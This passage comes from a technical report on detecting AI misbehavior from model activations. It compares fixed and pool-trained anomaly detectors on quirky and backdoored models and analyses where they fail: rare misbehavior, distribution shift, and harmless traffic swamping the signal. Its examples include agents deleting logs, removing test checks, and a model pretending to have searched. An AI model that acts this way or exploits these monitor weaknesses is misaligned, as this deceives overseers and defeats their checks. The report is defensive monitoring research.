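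| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.365* | 0.386* |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.741 | 0.791 |

The pool's average gain on Mistral is 0.065, and about nine-tenths of it comes from two tasks, sentiment and NLI. On five other tasks, the fixed detector was already perfect, so the pool could not improve on it.

The Llama averages include the three tasks marked with an asterisk, which had little or no misbehavior to find. Without them, the averages are 0.904 for QUE and 0.857 for Mahalanobis distance, so the gap stays at about 0.05. Over all ten tasks, the local outlier factor, another fixed detector, did better than Mahalanobis distance. It averaged 0.762, only 0.03 below QUE.

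Johnston and colleagues also tried a likelihood ratio, which fits one Gaussian to the trusted set and another to the pool and compares how well each explains an example. Averaged over single layers on Mistral, it scored 0.75, about the same as Mahalanobis distance, while QUE scored 0.81. Access to the pool was therefore not enough by itself to improve on Mahalanobis distance. The likelihood ratio may have done worse than QUE partly because it has to estimate a whole second covariance matrix from a small dataset, whereas QUE concentrates on the few directions that stand out most.

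Combining the layers raised the Mahalanobis average in the update from 0.74 to 0.87, about twice the improvement from adding the pool afterward. Builders with a fixed monitor on one layer should probably try more layers before collecting traffic.

What the detector reads also made a large difference on some tasks. EleutherAI tried attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the final yes-or-no answer. A fixed detector using these estimates scored 0.925 on NLI, better than QUE with activations, but only 0.434 on sentiment. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that read activations, but that scoring whole batches worked better than scoring examples one at a time.

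Training on labeled stand-ins for misbehavior worked less well than any of these. EleutherAI trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would also recognize Bob's errors. The probe averaged 0.642 on Mistral and scored at or below chance on the arithmetic tasks.

### What the harder questions did

Testing on hard questions was meant to create a moderate distribution shift, but on two tasks the shift was extreme. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. In the population task, the correct answers went from all "true" to all "false" because questions about smaller cities were defined as harder, which put the cities in the easy questions above the population threshold and those in the hard questions below it.

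A flip like this can make a detector rank examples backwards. On the hard SciQ questions where Alice and Bob disagree, Alice's answer is nearly always "false", so Bob's is nearly always "true", as in the trusted set. A detector sensitive to the answer will then rate Alice's examples as more anomalous than Bob's. On these questions, two fixed detectors based on probes that predict the model's answer had AUROCs of 0.123 and 0.079 on Mistral, far worse than guessing. QUE with activations scored 0.881 on the same questions but only 0.539 where Alice and Bob agreed, so its overall score was only 0.637.

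The population task had the same flip, but both detectors were perfect on Mistral. EleutherAI's plots of the activations may explain this. At layer 16, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice's examples from Bob's, and the second direction separated the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones. EleutherAI suggests the second direction may track city size. The shift and the misbehavior moved the activations in different directions, so a score could respond to one without the other.

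This separation would help less in deployment. EleutherAI's pool contained only hard questions, so difficulty shifted the whole pool together and added little to its variance. Real traffic mixes familiar and unfamiliar requests. If 20% of a pool is a harmless new type of request that shifts the activations by 5 standard deviations, it adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 to the variance in that direction. Misbehavior that makes up 1% of the pool and shifts the activations equally far adds only about 0.25. The top direction would then separate new requests from familiar ones, and the spectral score would flag the new requests.

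The point the detector measures from also matters, and a choice that works in a half-and-half test can fail on realistic traffic. Johnston and colleagues measured from the trusted mean rather than the pool's mean. If half the pool is misbehavior, the trusted mean is the better choice, because the pool's mean lies midway between the two groups and gives both about the same squared projection. When misbehavior is rare, a shift in the normal examples can make the pool's mean better. Suppose hard questions move normal examples from 0 to −3 along the top direction, and misbehavior adds 4, which puts the bad examples at +1. The squared distance from the trusted mean at 0 is then 9 for normal examples and 1 for bad ones, so the ranking is backwards. With ε at 1%, the pool's mean is −2.96, and the squared distance from it is almost 0 for normal examples and about 16 for bad ones.

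### Why detection was worse on Llama

The detectors worked about as well on Llama as on Mistral for arithmetic, but much worse for the other tasks. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* examines why. Llama had learned Bob's rules less firmly, was less confident in its answers and leaned more toward the correct answer even when the prompt named Bob. But it still clearly changed its behavior on the population and sentiment tasks, where QUE reached only 0.538 and 0.789. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behavior that matters in practice and that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

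The best predictor of success was how far apart the two groups lay in activation space. EleutherAI measured this as the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1 (SciQ was the main exception). But calculating the ratio requires knowing which examples are Bob's. The closest label-free substitute that EleutherAI found was the variance of the model's outputs, which explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation.

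Changing the detector did not solve the problem. EleutherAI also tried transforming activations before scoring them, using either a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into many mostly inactive features, or a normalizing flow, which reshapes them toward a simpler distribution. With suitable scores, both performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. Across tasks and layers, the results of two fixed activation detectors, Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, had a correlation of 0.97. If one detector fails on a type of misbehavior, another that uses the same activations will probably fail too.

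It is unclear whether more capable models are harder to monitor this way. Johnston and colleagues raise the possibility because Llama was the more capable of their two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Results from Keenan and colleagues suggest that the type of misbehavior matters more. They planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that activates when the prompt contains a fixed tag, and Mahalanobis distance detected it with an AUROC of 0.973. With a quarter as much backdoor training, the AUROC was only 0.790.

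In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC rose from 0.903 to 0.943 between two stages of training, although the backdoor already worked on 98% of triggered prompts at the earlier stage. So a behavior can be reliable before it is easy to detect, and a test on a heavily trained backdoor may overestimate how well a detector finds behavior the model has only recently learned.

### How the test differs from deployment

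The biggest difference is that misbehavior was common. In the published two-name data, each question appears once for Alice and once for Bob, so half the examples are quirky. The version with more names probably has a similar balance, since Johnston and colleagues say that SPECTRE's assumption that anomalies are rare does not hold in their experiments.

This makes the direction much easier to find. A shift of |Δ| adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the pool's variance, which is 0.25|Δ|² at ε = 50% and about 0.01|Δ|² at 1%. If whitening is exact and the pool has as many examples as the activations have dimensions, the added variance must be greater than 1 to be detectable. That requires a shift of 2 standard deviations at ε = 50%, 10 at 1% and 32 at 0.1%. We therefore can't tell from the quirky experiments how QUE would perform at the rates a company would expect to see.

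The detector also scored the same examples it had used to find its directions, and errors in those directions may cost more on new traffic. (EleutherAI's second update describes the pool differently, as easy examples from both Alice and Bob, but the first update and the paper both say that it was the test set.)

The triggers were simple as well. The names in the test set were new to the detector but not to the model, which had learned all 32 during fine-tuning. A detector could therefore succeed by finding the model's internal distinction between Alice-like and Bob-like names, without detecting the faulty reasoning. On Mistral, QUE scored 0.926 even on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. This could mean that it detected an unusual reason for an ordinary output, or only that it had learned to tell the names apart. EleutherAI found one connection between two late layers that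 played a large part in switching between Alice's and Bob's behavior on several tasks. Misbehavior that arises without a trigger may not depend on a connection like this.

Some of these differences could make real misbehavior easier to find. Bob's errors are small mistakes on yes-or-no questions, and deleting logs might change an agent's activations much more. The experiments cannot show whether this is true, and Johnston and colleagues call for benchmarks closer to the intended use.

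### Later tests

As of late 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the QUE comparison on language models. The closest follow-up is the weight-changing method of Keenan and colleagues. They expect its gain from batch scoring to depend on how much the anomalous examples share a mechanism. They also tested the method on quirky models and report that it separated examples both by the answer and by the persona behind it.

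These experiments also use test sets in which the cases to be detected are not rare. The image tests on CIFAR-10 used 5,000 clean images and 4,500 with the trigger, and the language-model tests used 313 prompts of each type. These proportions don't affect the expected AUROC of a fixed detector, but they can change the results of a detector that learns from the test batch.

### A procedure for checking a detector

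A more realistic check would keep the planted misbehavior and change the rest of the design. Builders could proceed as follows:

1. **Plant several behaviors.** Fine-tune a copy of the model to misbehave in a few different ways, at least one of them with a trigger based on the situation and not on a fixed word. Run all the traffic for the test, including the trusted examples, through this same copy. Otherwise the detector may only pick up differences between the copy and the original.
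2. **Confirm each case.** Count an example as misbehavior only if the model actually misbehaved. Keenan and colleagues did this by excluding triggered prompts that failed to activate the backdoor.
3. **Build pools at realistic rates.** Mix the planted cases into ordinary recent traffic at, say, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and also prepare a pool with none. Repeat each mixture with different random samples, since results with few cases vary a lot.
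4. **Fix the settings in advance.** Choose the layers, the number of directions and α using one planted behavior, then test on the others. The "best layer" results in EleutherAI's update came from choosing the layer with the highest average AUROC, which requires labels that a company would not have.
5. **Score later traffic.** Fit the detector to one period and test it on the next, using planted cases that were not in the pool.
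6. **Report the catch rate at a low false positive rate.** Do this for each behavior separately, and compare the result with a fixed monitor that uses the same trusted set and layers.

The last step matters because AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is. QUE's AUROC of 0.975 on the sentiment task is one of the best results in the experiments. If the normal and quirky scores were both Gaussian with the same spread, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 67% of the misbehavior at a 1% false positive rate, and about 38% at 0.1%. EleutherAI's publications report only AUROCs, so the actual catch rates are unknown.

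The threshold should be set on ordinary examples from the later traffic that reviewers have checked as far as possible. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting it on the trusted set, but if the later traffic has shifted, a threshold that flags 1% of trusted examples may flag a much larger share of the later ones.

Only the unlabeled pool needs to contain misbehavior at a realistic rate. The test set can contain as many planted cases as the builders can produce, because once the detector is final, its catch rate depends only on the planted cases and its false positive rate only on the normal ones. About 400 planted cases would be enough to measure the catch rate to within 5 percentage points. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value would take about 100,000 normal examples.

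One useful control is to fit a detector to a pool without planted misbehavior. If it catches the planted cases as well as a detector fitted to a pool that contains them, the improvement over the fixed monitor comes from something other than learning about the misbehavior, perhaps from more recent examples of normal traffic. A second control would add a harmless new type of request at the same rate as the misbehavior. If the detector flags these requests as often as it flags the misbehavior, reviewers will probably spend much of their time on ordinary changes in use.

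## Training a detector on the unlabeled pool

The detectors in the quirky-model experiments scored the same examples they had learned from. A company needs a detector for traffic that has not arrived yet. It could save the directions of excess variance and project new examples onto them, but several research groups have gone further and used the scores to train a classifier:

1. Score every example in the pool with an outlier score, such as the spectral score.
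2. Choose a threshold and give every example above it a provisional label of "misbehavior".
3. Train a classifier to separate these examples from normal ones, taken either from the trusted reference set or from the rest of the pool.
4. Run the classifier on new traffic.

Many provisional labels will be wrong, but the classifier can still improve on the score that produced them. In the earlier Gaussian example, with 100 activations and misbehavior making up 1% of a pool of 10,000, the spectral score flagged 97 misbehaving examples and 99 normal ones. The normal ones came about equally from both ends of the direction, so their average is roughly the normal mean. A line from the normal mean to the average of all 196 flagged examples still points toward the misbehavior. Its squared overlap with the true direction is about 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the eigenvector. At a 1% false positive rate,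 a detector using this line would catch about 99% of new misbehavior, up from 97%.

### SAL

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAL ("separate and learn"), the method with the most developed theory. SAL was designed for image classifiers, to detect inputs of a kind the classifier was never trained to handle, such as a photo of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. These out-of-distribution inputs correspond to misbehavior in this report.

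SAL scores images by their gradients. An image's gradient is the change to the network's weights that would reduce its error on that image fastest. The method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on trusted images with known classes, and compute the average gradient ḡ over those images.
2. For each image x in the pool, compute the gradient g(x), using the classifier's own prediction in place of the unknown class.
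3. Subtract ḡ from each gradient and find the top singular vector v of the results, which is the direction along which they have the largest total squared length.
4. Score each image by ((g(x) − ḡ) · v)².
5. Set the threshold so that 95% of trusted images score below it, and treat the pool images above it as candidate outliers.
6. Add an extra output to the network, and continue training it to separate trusted images from candidate outliers while still classifying the trusted ones.

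A network that has learned its normal images well makes only small errors on them, so their gradients are small. Outliers tend to produce larger gradients because the network is less certain about them. The score does not use whitening, and it measures deviation from the trusted mean, so both a shift of the whole pool and excess variance raise scores.

Du and colleagues tested SAL with CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, as the normal data. They used 25,000 images as the trusted set and mixed other CIFAR-100 images with outliers from one of five datasets, so that outliers made up 10% of the mix. The test outliers were new images from the same outlier dataset. The table gives averages over the five datasets. The "missed" column is the share of outliers a detector misses when it flags 5% of normal images.

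| Method | Uses the pool | Outliers missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 59.6% | 0.820 |
| ASH (prunes activations before scoring) | No | 42.8% | 0.878 |
| Outlier Exposure (trains for low confidence on the pool) | Yes | 18.9% | 0.951 |
| WOODS (variant) | Yes | 7.8% | 0.974 |
| SAL | Yes | 1.9% | 0.995 |

Most of this performance comes from the second stage. When the researchers scored test images directly, without training the extra output, the method missed 33.6% of outliers. The score can only use the network's existing features, which training can change.

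SAL's lead over WOODS was smaller when the outliers were harder to detect. With half of the CIFAR-100 classes as normal data and the other half as outliers, SAL missed 29.7% of the outliers, compared with 41.3% for WOODS. This test is probably closer to finding misbehavior, since an agent that cheats on a coding task produces work that looks much like honest work.

### What the theorem bounds

Du and colleagues proved bounds on both kinds of error in the provisional labels, and then on the error of the final detector. The bounds depend on these quantities:

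- R*, the lowest average loss that any classifier of the chosen type can achieve on normal data;
- ζ, a lower limit on the distance between the average gradient of the pool and that of normal data, for any classifier that fits normal data well;
- d, the number of weights in the classifier;
- n and m, the sizes of the trusted set and the pool.

The share of normal pool examples that SAL wrongly flags is at most a constant times R*/T, where T is the threshold, plus sampling errors that shrink as n and m grow. The share of outliers it fails to flag has a similar bound, whose main term disappears if

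ζ ≥ 2.011√(8βR*) + 1.011√ε.

β measures how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change. If both conditions hold and the samples are large enough, then with a probability of at least 0.89, the final detector's error is close to the lowest that its type of classifier could achieve with true labels.

The condition on ζ is harder to meet when outliers are rare. Outliers make up a share ε of the pool, so the pool's average gradient differs from the normal average by only ε times as much as the outliers' average does. If R* is zero, the outliers' average gradient must differ from the normal one by at least 1.011/√ε, in the paper's units. That is 3.2 at ε = 10%, 10 at 1% and 32 at 0.1%. As ε falls, the required difference grows at the same rate as in the 2018 condition for spectral signatures. Du and colleagues checked their condition on one pair of datasets and it held easily, but the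 lowest share of outliers they tried was 5%.

The sampling errors further limit the guarantee, because they are small only if both samples are much larger than d/ε². These experiments used 25,000 trusted images, far fewer than the number of weights in a modern network. As with SPECTRE, the theorem does not fully explain the good experimental results.

### How wrong labels affect the detector

In one set of tests, Du and colleagues counted the errors in the provisional labels. The normal data were again CIFAR-100 images, and the outliers were photographs of textures. The fourth column below is calculated from their error rates.

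| ε | Outliers the first stage missed | Normal images it flagged | Provisional labels that were right | Outliers the final detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 81% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.6% |

The final detector did almost as well when 52% of the provisional labels were correct as when 94% were. The labels would be much less accurate at lower contamination rates. If the error rates in the top row still held at ε = 1%, only 17% of the labels would be correct.

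Whether that matters depends on which normal examples get the wrong labels. Suppose a coding agent's pool has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are cheating. All the cheating examples are edits that remove checks from tests, as are 1% of the normal examples. Another 2% of the normal examples are documentation in Japanese, which is unusual but harmless. The first stage flags 70 of the 100 cheating examples and 297 of the 9,900 normal ones, so 19% of the examples it flags are cheating.

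The table compares two cases. In one, the 297 errors are a random sample of normal traffic. In the other, they include all 198 Japanese examples, and the other 99 are drawn at random. Each figure is a type's share of the examples in question, divided by its share of trusted traffic. A well-trained classifier ranks the types in the order of these figures, for the same reason that a classifier comparing the pool with trusted data does.

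| Type of traffic | Whole pool, no filtering | Flagged examples, random errors | Flagged examples, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that remove checks | 1.99 | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| Japanese documentation | 0.99 | 0.8 | 27.0 |
| Everything else | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With random errors, the classifier ranks the edits that remove checks first, and filtering has made the signal ten times stronger. With clustered errors, it ranks Japanese documentation first. The number of wrong labels is the same in both cases, but in the second the classifier learns that a harmless type of traffic is misbehavior, and more data would make it learn this more reliably.

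Outlier scores are highest for whatever varies most, so the errors they produce are likely to be similar to each other. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the final detector, and it would be more useful to know whether the wrong labels have something in common.

The first stage also missed 30 cheating examples. SAL leaves them out of training because it takes its normal examples from the trusted set. Methods without a trusted set label them as normal. Thirty mislabeled examples among more than 9,600 would usually do little harm, but if they were all the same kind of cheating, the classifier would learn to treat that kind as normal.

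### Training on the whole mixture

The table's first column suggests a way to avoid clustered errors, which is to skip the filtering. WOODS, from Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, does this by extending the theory of Blanchard and colleagues to neural networks. It trains a network to call as little of the pool normal as possible, under two constraints:

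- it may flag at most 5% of the trusted examples;
- its loss on its ordinary classification task may be at most twice what it was before.

If the normal examples in the pool resemble the trusted set, the network cannot flag much more than 5% of them, so it can flag more of the pool only by flagging outliers. The number of flagged examples changes in jumps, which gradient descent cannot optimize directly, so WOODS replaces it with a smooth approximation. WOODS enforces the constraints with a penalty that grows while the network violates them.

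On CIFAR-100 at ε = 10%, WOODS missed 11.5% of outliers. The 7.8% in the earlier table comes from a variant that adds a small separate network for detection. SAL missed only 1.9%. This suggests that on these images, the stronger signal from filtering helped more than protection against clustered errors. But the outliers came from different datasets, so few normal images would have looked like them.

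WOODS also has difficulty with rare outliers. In tests where the outliers were a large assortment of web images, it missed 45.0% of them at ε = 50%, 55.5% at 10% and 62.5% at 5%. The theory predicts worse detection as ε falls, because the error bound has a factor of 1/ε.

### Filtering with the median

*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) keeps SAL's second stage but changes the filter. It takes the median of each gradient coordinate over the pool, then measures how far the resulting vector is from the average trusted gradient. It calculates how much removing each example would shrink this distance, discards the examples whose removal would shrink it most, and repeats until further removals make little difference. The discarded examples become the candidate outliers.

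The median limits how far a minority of outliers can move each coordinate, but the theoretical guarantee is weak for rare outliers. The bound on the share of outliers that the filter misses includes the term (1 − ε)/(2ε), where ε is the fraction of the pool that is outliers. This term is 4.5 at ε = 10% and 49.5 at ε = 1%. A share cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless outliers make up more than a third of the pool. The bound also applies to an ideal filter that finds the best possible subset and is given the number of normal examples to keep, whereas the practical algorithm removes examples greedily.

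The main experiments used pools in which half the images were outliers. On CIFAR-100, Medix missed 5.4% of outliers and WOODS missed 6.7%. Abbas and colleagues left SAL out of this comparison, but Du and colleagues had tested it with the same network type, datasets and contamination rate, and it missed 1.4% on average. The median filter therefore does not appear to improve on SAL.

Medix would also need different settings for rare misbehavior. In these experiments it removed between 4,000 and 20,000 examples at a time. A pool of 25,000 with ε at 1% would contain only 250 examples of misbehavior, so even the smallest of these batches would include at least 3,750 normal examples.

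### When later outliers are of a new kind

A trained classifier learns the kinds of outlier in its pool, and most of the results above come from tests on those same kinds. SAL and WOODS both did much worse when tested on other kinds.

To test SAL, the researchers used CIFAR-10 as normal data and assorted web images as the outliers in the pool, then tested on the usual five datasets. SAL missed an average of 7.5% of outliers, compared with 0.7% when the pool's outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers. The best fixed detector they compared missed 10.3%, so SAL's advantage shrank from 9.6 percentage points to 2.8.

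The drop was larger for WOODS on CIFAR-100. With assorted web images in the pool, it missed an average of 54.3% of outliers from the five datasets, up from 11.5%. ASH, a fixed detector that uses no pool, missed 42.8% on the same datasets.

In these tests, training on the pool therefore mainly helped the classifier catch more misbehavior of the kinds the pool already contained. A company whose model has deleted logs in the past could reasonably expect such a classifier to catch more log deletions, but should not count on it to recognize an agent that has started copying passwords.

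### HaloScope and false statements

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) applied the recipe to language models to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The pool consists of a model's answers to questions, some true and some false, and there is no trusted set.

HaloScope takes the activations f at the last token of each answer, from a single layer, and subtracts the pool's mean μ. It finds the top k singular vectors v₁, …, vₖ and scores each answer by

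(1/k) · [σ₁((f − μ) · v₁)² + … + σₖ((f − μ) · vₖ)²],

where σ₁, …, σₖ are the singular values, which are larger for directions in which the pool varies more. Answers above a threshold get the provisional label "false" and the rest get "true". A small neural network then learns to tell the two groups apart from the same activations. Like SAL, HaloScope does not use whitening.

Du and colleagues used four question-answering datasets and set aside a quarter of each to test the method. They counted an answer as true if a program rated it similar enough to a reference answer. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

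| Dataset | Questions | Best other method | HaloScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 0.680 | 0.786 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 9,960 | 0.760 | 0.774 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 7,983 | 0.747 | 0.764 |
| TyDi QA (reading comprehension) | 3,696 | 0.804 | 0.940 |

The gains were large on two datasets and under 0.02 on the others. On TriviaQA and CoQA, the best method besides HaloScope generates several answers to each question and checks how similar they are. This takes much more computing than HaloScope, which generates only one answer.

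On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained on true labels for the whole pool scored 0.810, only 0.024 more than HaloScope. That difference is too small to rely on, because the test set had only about 200 questions and HaloScope's score fell to 0.764 with a different random split. Its score also rose from 0.755 to 0.786 when the pool grew from 500 answers to 512, although 12 extra answers should hardly matter.

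The paper does not state what share of the answers was false. It describes false answers as a small to moderate minority in practice, but TruthfulQA was written to provoke false answers, so the share in that dataset may have been high. These results therefore provide little evidence about rare misbehavior.

In HaloScope, summing scores across all layers reduced the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.786 to 0.658. EleutherAI, however, found that combining layers helped a great deal when it used Mahalanobis distance. One likely reason for the difference is that HaloScope doesn't scale its scores by normal variation, so layers with large activations can dominate the sum. Another is that HaloScope chose its single best layer using labeled examples.

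### VLMGuard and malicious prompts

*VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, revised in 2026) used nearly the same score and training step to detect malicious prompts sent to vision-language models, which take both images and text. Such prompts are misuse by people, not misbehavior by the model, but the tests are useful because only about 0.5% of the prompts in each pool were malicious.

The table gives AUROCs with activations from the open model LLaVA 1.6. GPT-5.4 judged each prompt directly. HiddenDetect is another detector that reads activations, and GuardRank is a supervised detector trained on fully labeled datasets.

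| Sources of the prompts | Normal and malicious prompts in the pool | GPT-5.4 | HiddenDetect | VLMGuard | GuardRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV and GPT4V | 16,023 and 80 | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.966 | 0.980 |
| VLGuard and MLLMGuard | 977 and 4 | 0.864 | 0.889 | 0.919 | 0.922 |
| VLGuard and MSSBench | 1,275 and 6 | 0.876 | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.881 |

VLMGuard came close to GuardRank on two tests and beat it on the third. But GuardRank is a different kind of detector, so its results do not show how well VLMGuard's own classifier would do with true labels.

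The malicious prompts often came from different datasets than the normal ones, so a detector could have learned to recognize the dataset instead of the malicious content. Fang and colleagues checked for this by taking both kinds of prompt from one dataset, VLGuard. The method still scored 0.911 with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

They also reported catch rates at low false positive rates. With Qwen on the VLGuard and MLLMGuard test, the detector had an AUROC of 0.944 and caught 74.5% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. If 50 of 10,000 prompts were malicious, it would catch about 37 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 33.3%, but this figure is very uncertain because the test had only 558 normal prompts, too few to allow even one false alarm at that rate.

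The second stage seems to make the detector less sensitive to harmless changes in wording. Translating normal prompts into another language and back raised their subspace scores, which then overlapped more with those of malicious prompts. The trained classifier separated the two groups better.

Another test added 200 harmless exam-style questions to the pool and 200 more to the test set. By one measure, the activations for these questions differed more from those for normal prompts than the activations for malicious prompts did. The classifier still gave the exam-style questions low scores. This is encouraging because the earlier variance calculations suggest that a distribution shift could easily determine the top direction. But the pool included the new type of question, and the published plot does not give a false positive rate for these questions.

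### Why so few malicious prompts were enough

With Qwen on the VLGuard and MSSBench test, the first stage flagged 20 prompts as malicious, but 15 of them (75%) were normal. It labeled 1,261 prompts normal, one of which was malicious. The classifier trained on these labels still reached an AUROC of 0.920. When the pool contained only one malicious prompt, the AUROC was 0.882.

A single malicious prompt among almost 1,300 gives a detector very little information about malicious prompts in general, and it would normally barely affect the directions of greatest variance. More plausibly, normal prompts already vary a lot in certain directions, and malicious prompts happen to be extreme in them. The method would then work as a fixed monitor that gets its measure of normal variation from the pool. Testing it on a pool with no malicious prompts, like the control suggested for planted misbehavior,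 would show how much it learns from the malicious ones.

The malicious prompts do appear to help, since the AUROC rose to 0.967 at ε = 10%. With the same malicious prompts in the pool, increasing the number of normal prompts from 100 to 1,275 lowered the AUROC from 0.978 to 0.920. Fang and colleagues suggest removing normal prompts from the pool periodically, but a company would first have to know which prompts were normal.

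### How unlabeled these methods are

HaloScope and VLMGuard each used 100 labeled examples to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. The examples were separate from the pool and the test set, but they gave the methods information that a method without labels would not have.

In VLMGuard's smaller tests, the unlabeled pool contained only 4 or 6 malicious prompts, and the labeled sample of 100 may well have contained more. If half of the labeled prompts were malicious, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 prompts of random traffic to find that many at ε = 0.5%. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labeled examples could noticeably improve a probe, so a fair comparison should include a detector trained directly on the same 100 labeled prompts.

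The labels can also be used to determine whether high or low scores indicate bad examples. Both methods rely on the assumption that bad examples score high because they are rare and therefore lie far from the pool's mean. If a fraction ε of the pool is bad and the means of the two groups are |Δ| apart, the bad group's mean is (1 − ε)|Δ| from the pool's mean and the normal group's is ε|Δ| from it. When ε is above 50%, the normal group's mean is farther away, so normal examples should score higher unless the bad examples vary more.

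Yet VLMGuard had an AUROC of 0.958 when 90% of the pool was malicious, which rarity cannot explain. Either malicious prompts vary more than normal ones, or Fang and colleagues used the labeled sample to choose settings where high scores happened to indicate malicious prompts. They chose the layer and the number of directions by the score's AUROC on that sample, which rules out any setting that gave normal prompts generally higher scores than malicious ones.

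The image methods depend on labels to different degrees. SAL can set its threshold from trusted data alone, but its trusted images need class labels. Katz-Samuels and colleagues used known outliers to validate WOODS. Abbas and colleagues chose Medix's settings to maximize detection performance, which they could measure only with labeled outliers.

A company without real cases could choose the settings with planted misbehavior, as in the checking procedure described earlier. The choice of layer had a large effect in HaloScope's tests, so it is safer to use one that works reasonably well for several planted behaviors. The threshold mattered less in VLMGuard's tests, where the AUROC stayed above 0.90 whether the first stage flagged 10% or 40% of the pool.

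## Reviewing what the method turns up

A direction of excess variance means that the pool contains something the trusted reference set lacks or has much less of. This could be misbehavior, such as an agent deleting logs, or harmless new traffic, such as requests from a school that has just bought a subscription. The covariance matrix doesn't measure harm, so someone has to read examples from each direction and decide what they are.

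### A harmless customer in the top direction

The 100-dimension example shows how much this matters. As before, whitening is exact, and 1% of the 10,000 examples are misbehavior, shifted by 5 standard deviations. A new customer's harmless work now makes up 5% of the pool and shifts the activations by 4 standard deviations, at right angles to the misbehavior shift.

The customer's traffic adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76 to the variance in its direction, while the misbehavior adds only 0.25 in its own. Each of the customer's examples is closer to the normal mean than a typical misbehaving one, but there are five times as many customer examples, so the top direction is the customer's. The observed eigenvalues are about 1.78 and 1.30, both above the noise edge of 1.21, so the builders would keep both directions.

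The table gives approximate results for new examples from the same mixture, counting the customer's work as normal.

| Score | AUROC | Misbehavior caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.86 | 20% |
| Spectral score, top direction only | 0.48 | almost none |
| QUE score (α = 4) | 0.89 | under 1% |
| Squared projections on both directions, added up | 0.98 | 44% |
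| Squared projection on the second direction alone | 0.998 | 97% |

The QUE score weights the customer's direction about three times as heavily as the misbehavior's, so the customer's traffic fills the top of the ranking. Reviewers start there, and QUE does far worse there than plain Mahalanobis distance. QUE's AUROC doesn't show this because the customer accounts for only a twentieth of normal traffic. SPECTRE's weights favor the top direction even more and would give an AUROC of about 0.82, also below that of Mahalanobis distance.

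Scoring each direction separately recovers the misbehavior. If the builders set each threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary examples, they get two lists. The first has about 540 examples, four-fifths of them from the new customer. The second has about 200, half of them misbehavior. Reading 20 examples from each list would probably be enough to tell which direction corresponds to the misbehavior.

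Real data may not separate this neatly. Eigenvectors are always at right angles to each other, but the shifts that two groups cause may not be. If two groups add nearly the same variance, the computed directions can fall anywhere in the plane that contains both shifts, so each list mixes the groups. In that case, it is safer to plot the examples on both directions at once and look for clusters.

Once reviewers have judged the customer harmless, the builders can add some of its traffic to the trusted set, in about the proportion it has in the pool. Whitening then treats variation in the customer's direction as normal, and the misbehavior becomes the top direction. This makes the method somewhat less sensitive, because whitening would now shrink any later misbehavior in the customer's direction by a factor of about 1.3 (the square root of 1.76). Reviewers should also read more than a few examples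 before trusting a cluster, because someone could have planted it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Finding the right direction does not guarantee a useful list. If a detector catches a share t of misbehavior and has a false positive rate f, then

share of flags that are right = tε / (tε + f(1 − ε)).

Suppose t is 97% and f is 1%, as for the spectral score in the original example. The table shows what reviewers would see in a million examples.

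| ε | Misbehavior flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,700 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 970 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.035% | about 340 | about 10,000 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 97 | about 10,000 | 1% |

The third row uses the measured rate of a real misbehavior called "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did this in about 35 of every 100,000 replies.

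These figures are optimistic when misbehavior is rare, because they were calculated as if the detector works just as well then. For the spectral score, that is true only if the pool is much larger.

A stricter threshold helps if the builders can accept missing some cases. In the Gaussian example with a million examples and ε at 0.1%, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of correct flags to nearly half, and the detector still catches about 90% of the misbehavior. Real activations have heavier tails, so the stricter threshold may miss more misbehavior than it does in this example.

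Companies that monitor large volumes of traffic have to keep the number of alerts very low. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps) in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. At a false positive rate of 1%, the same traffic would have produced at least 100,000 false alarms.

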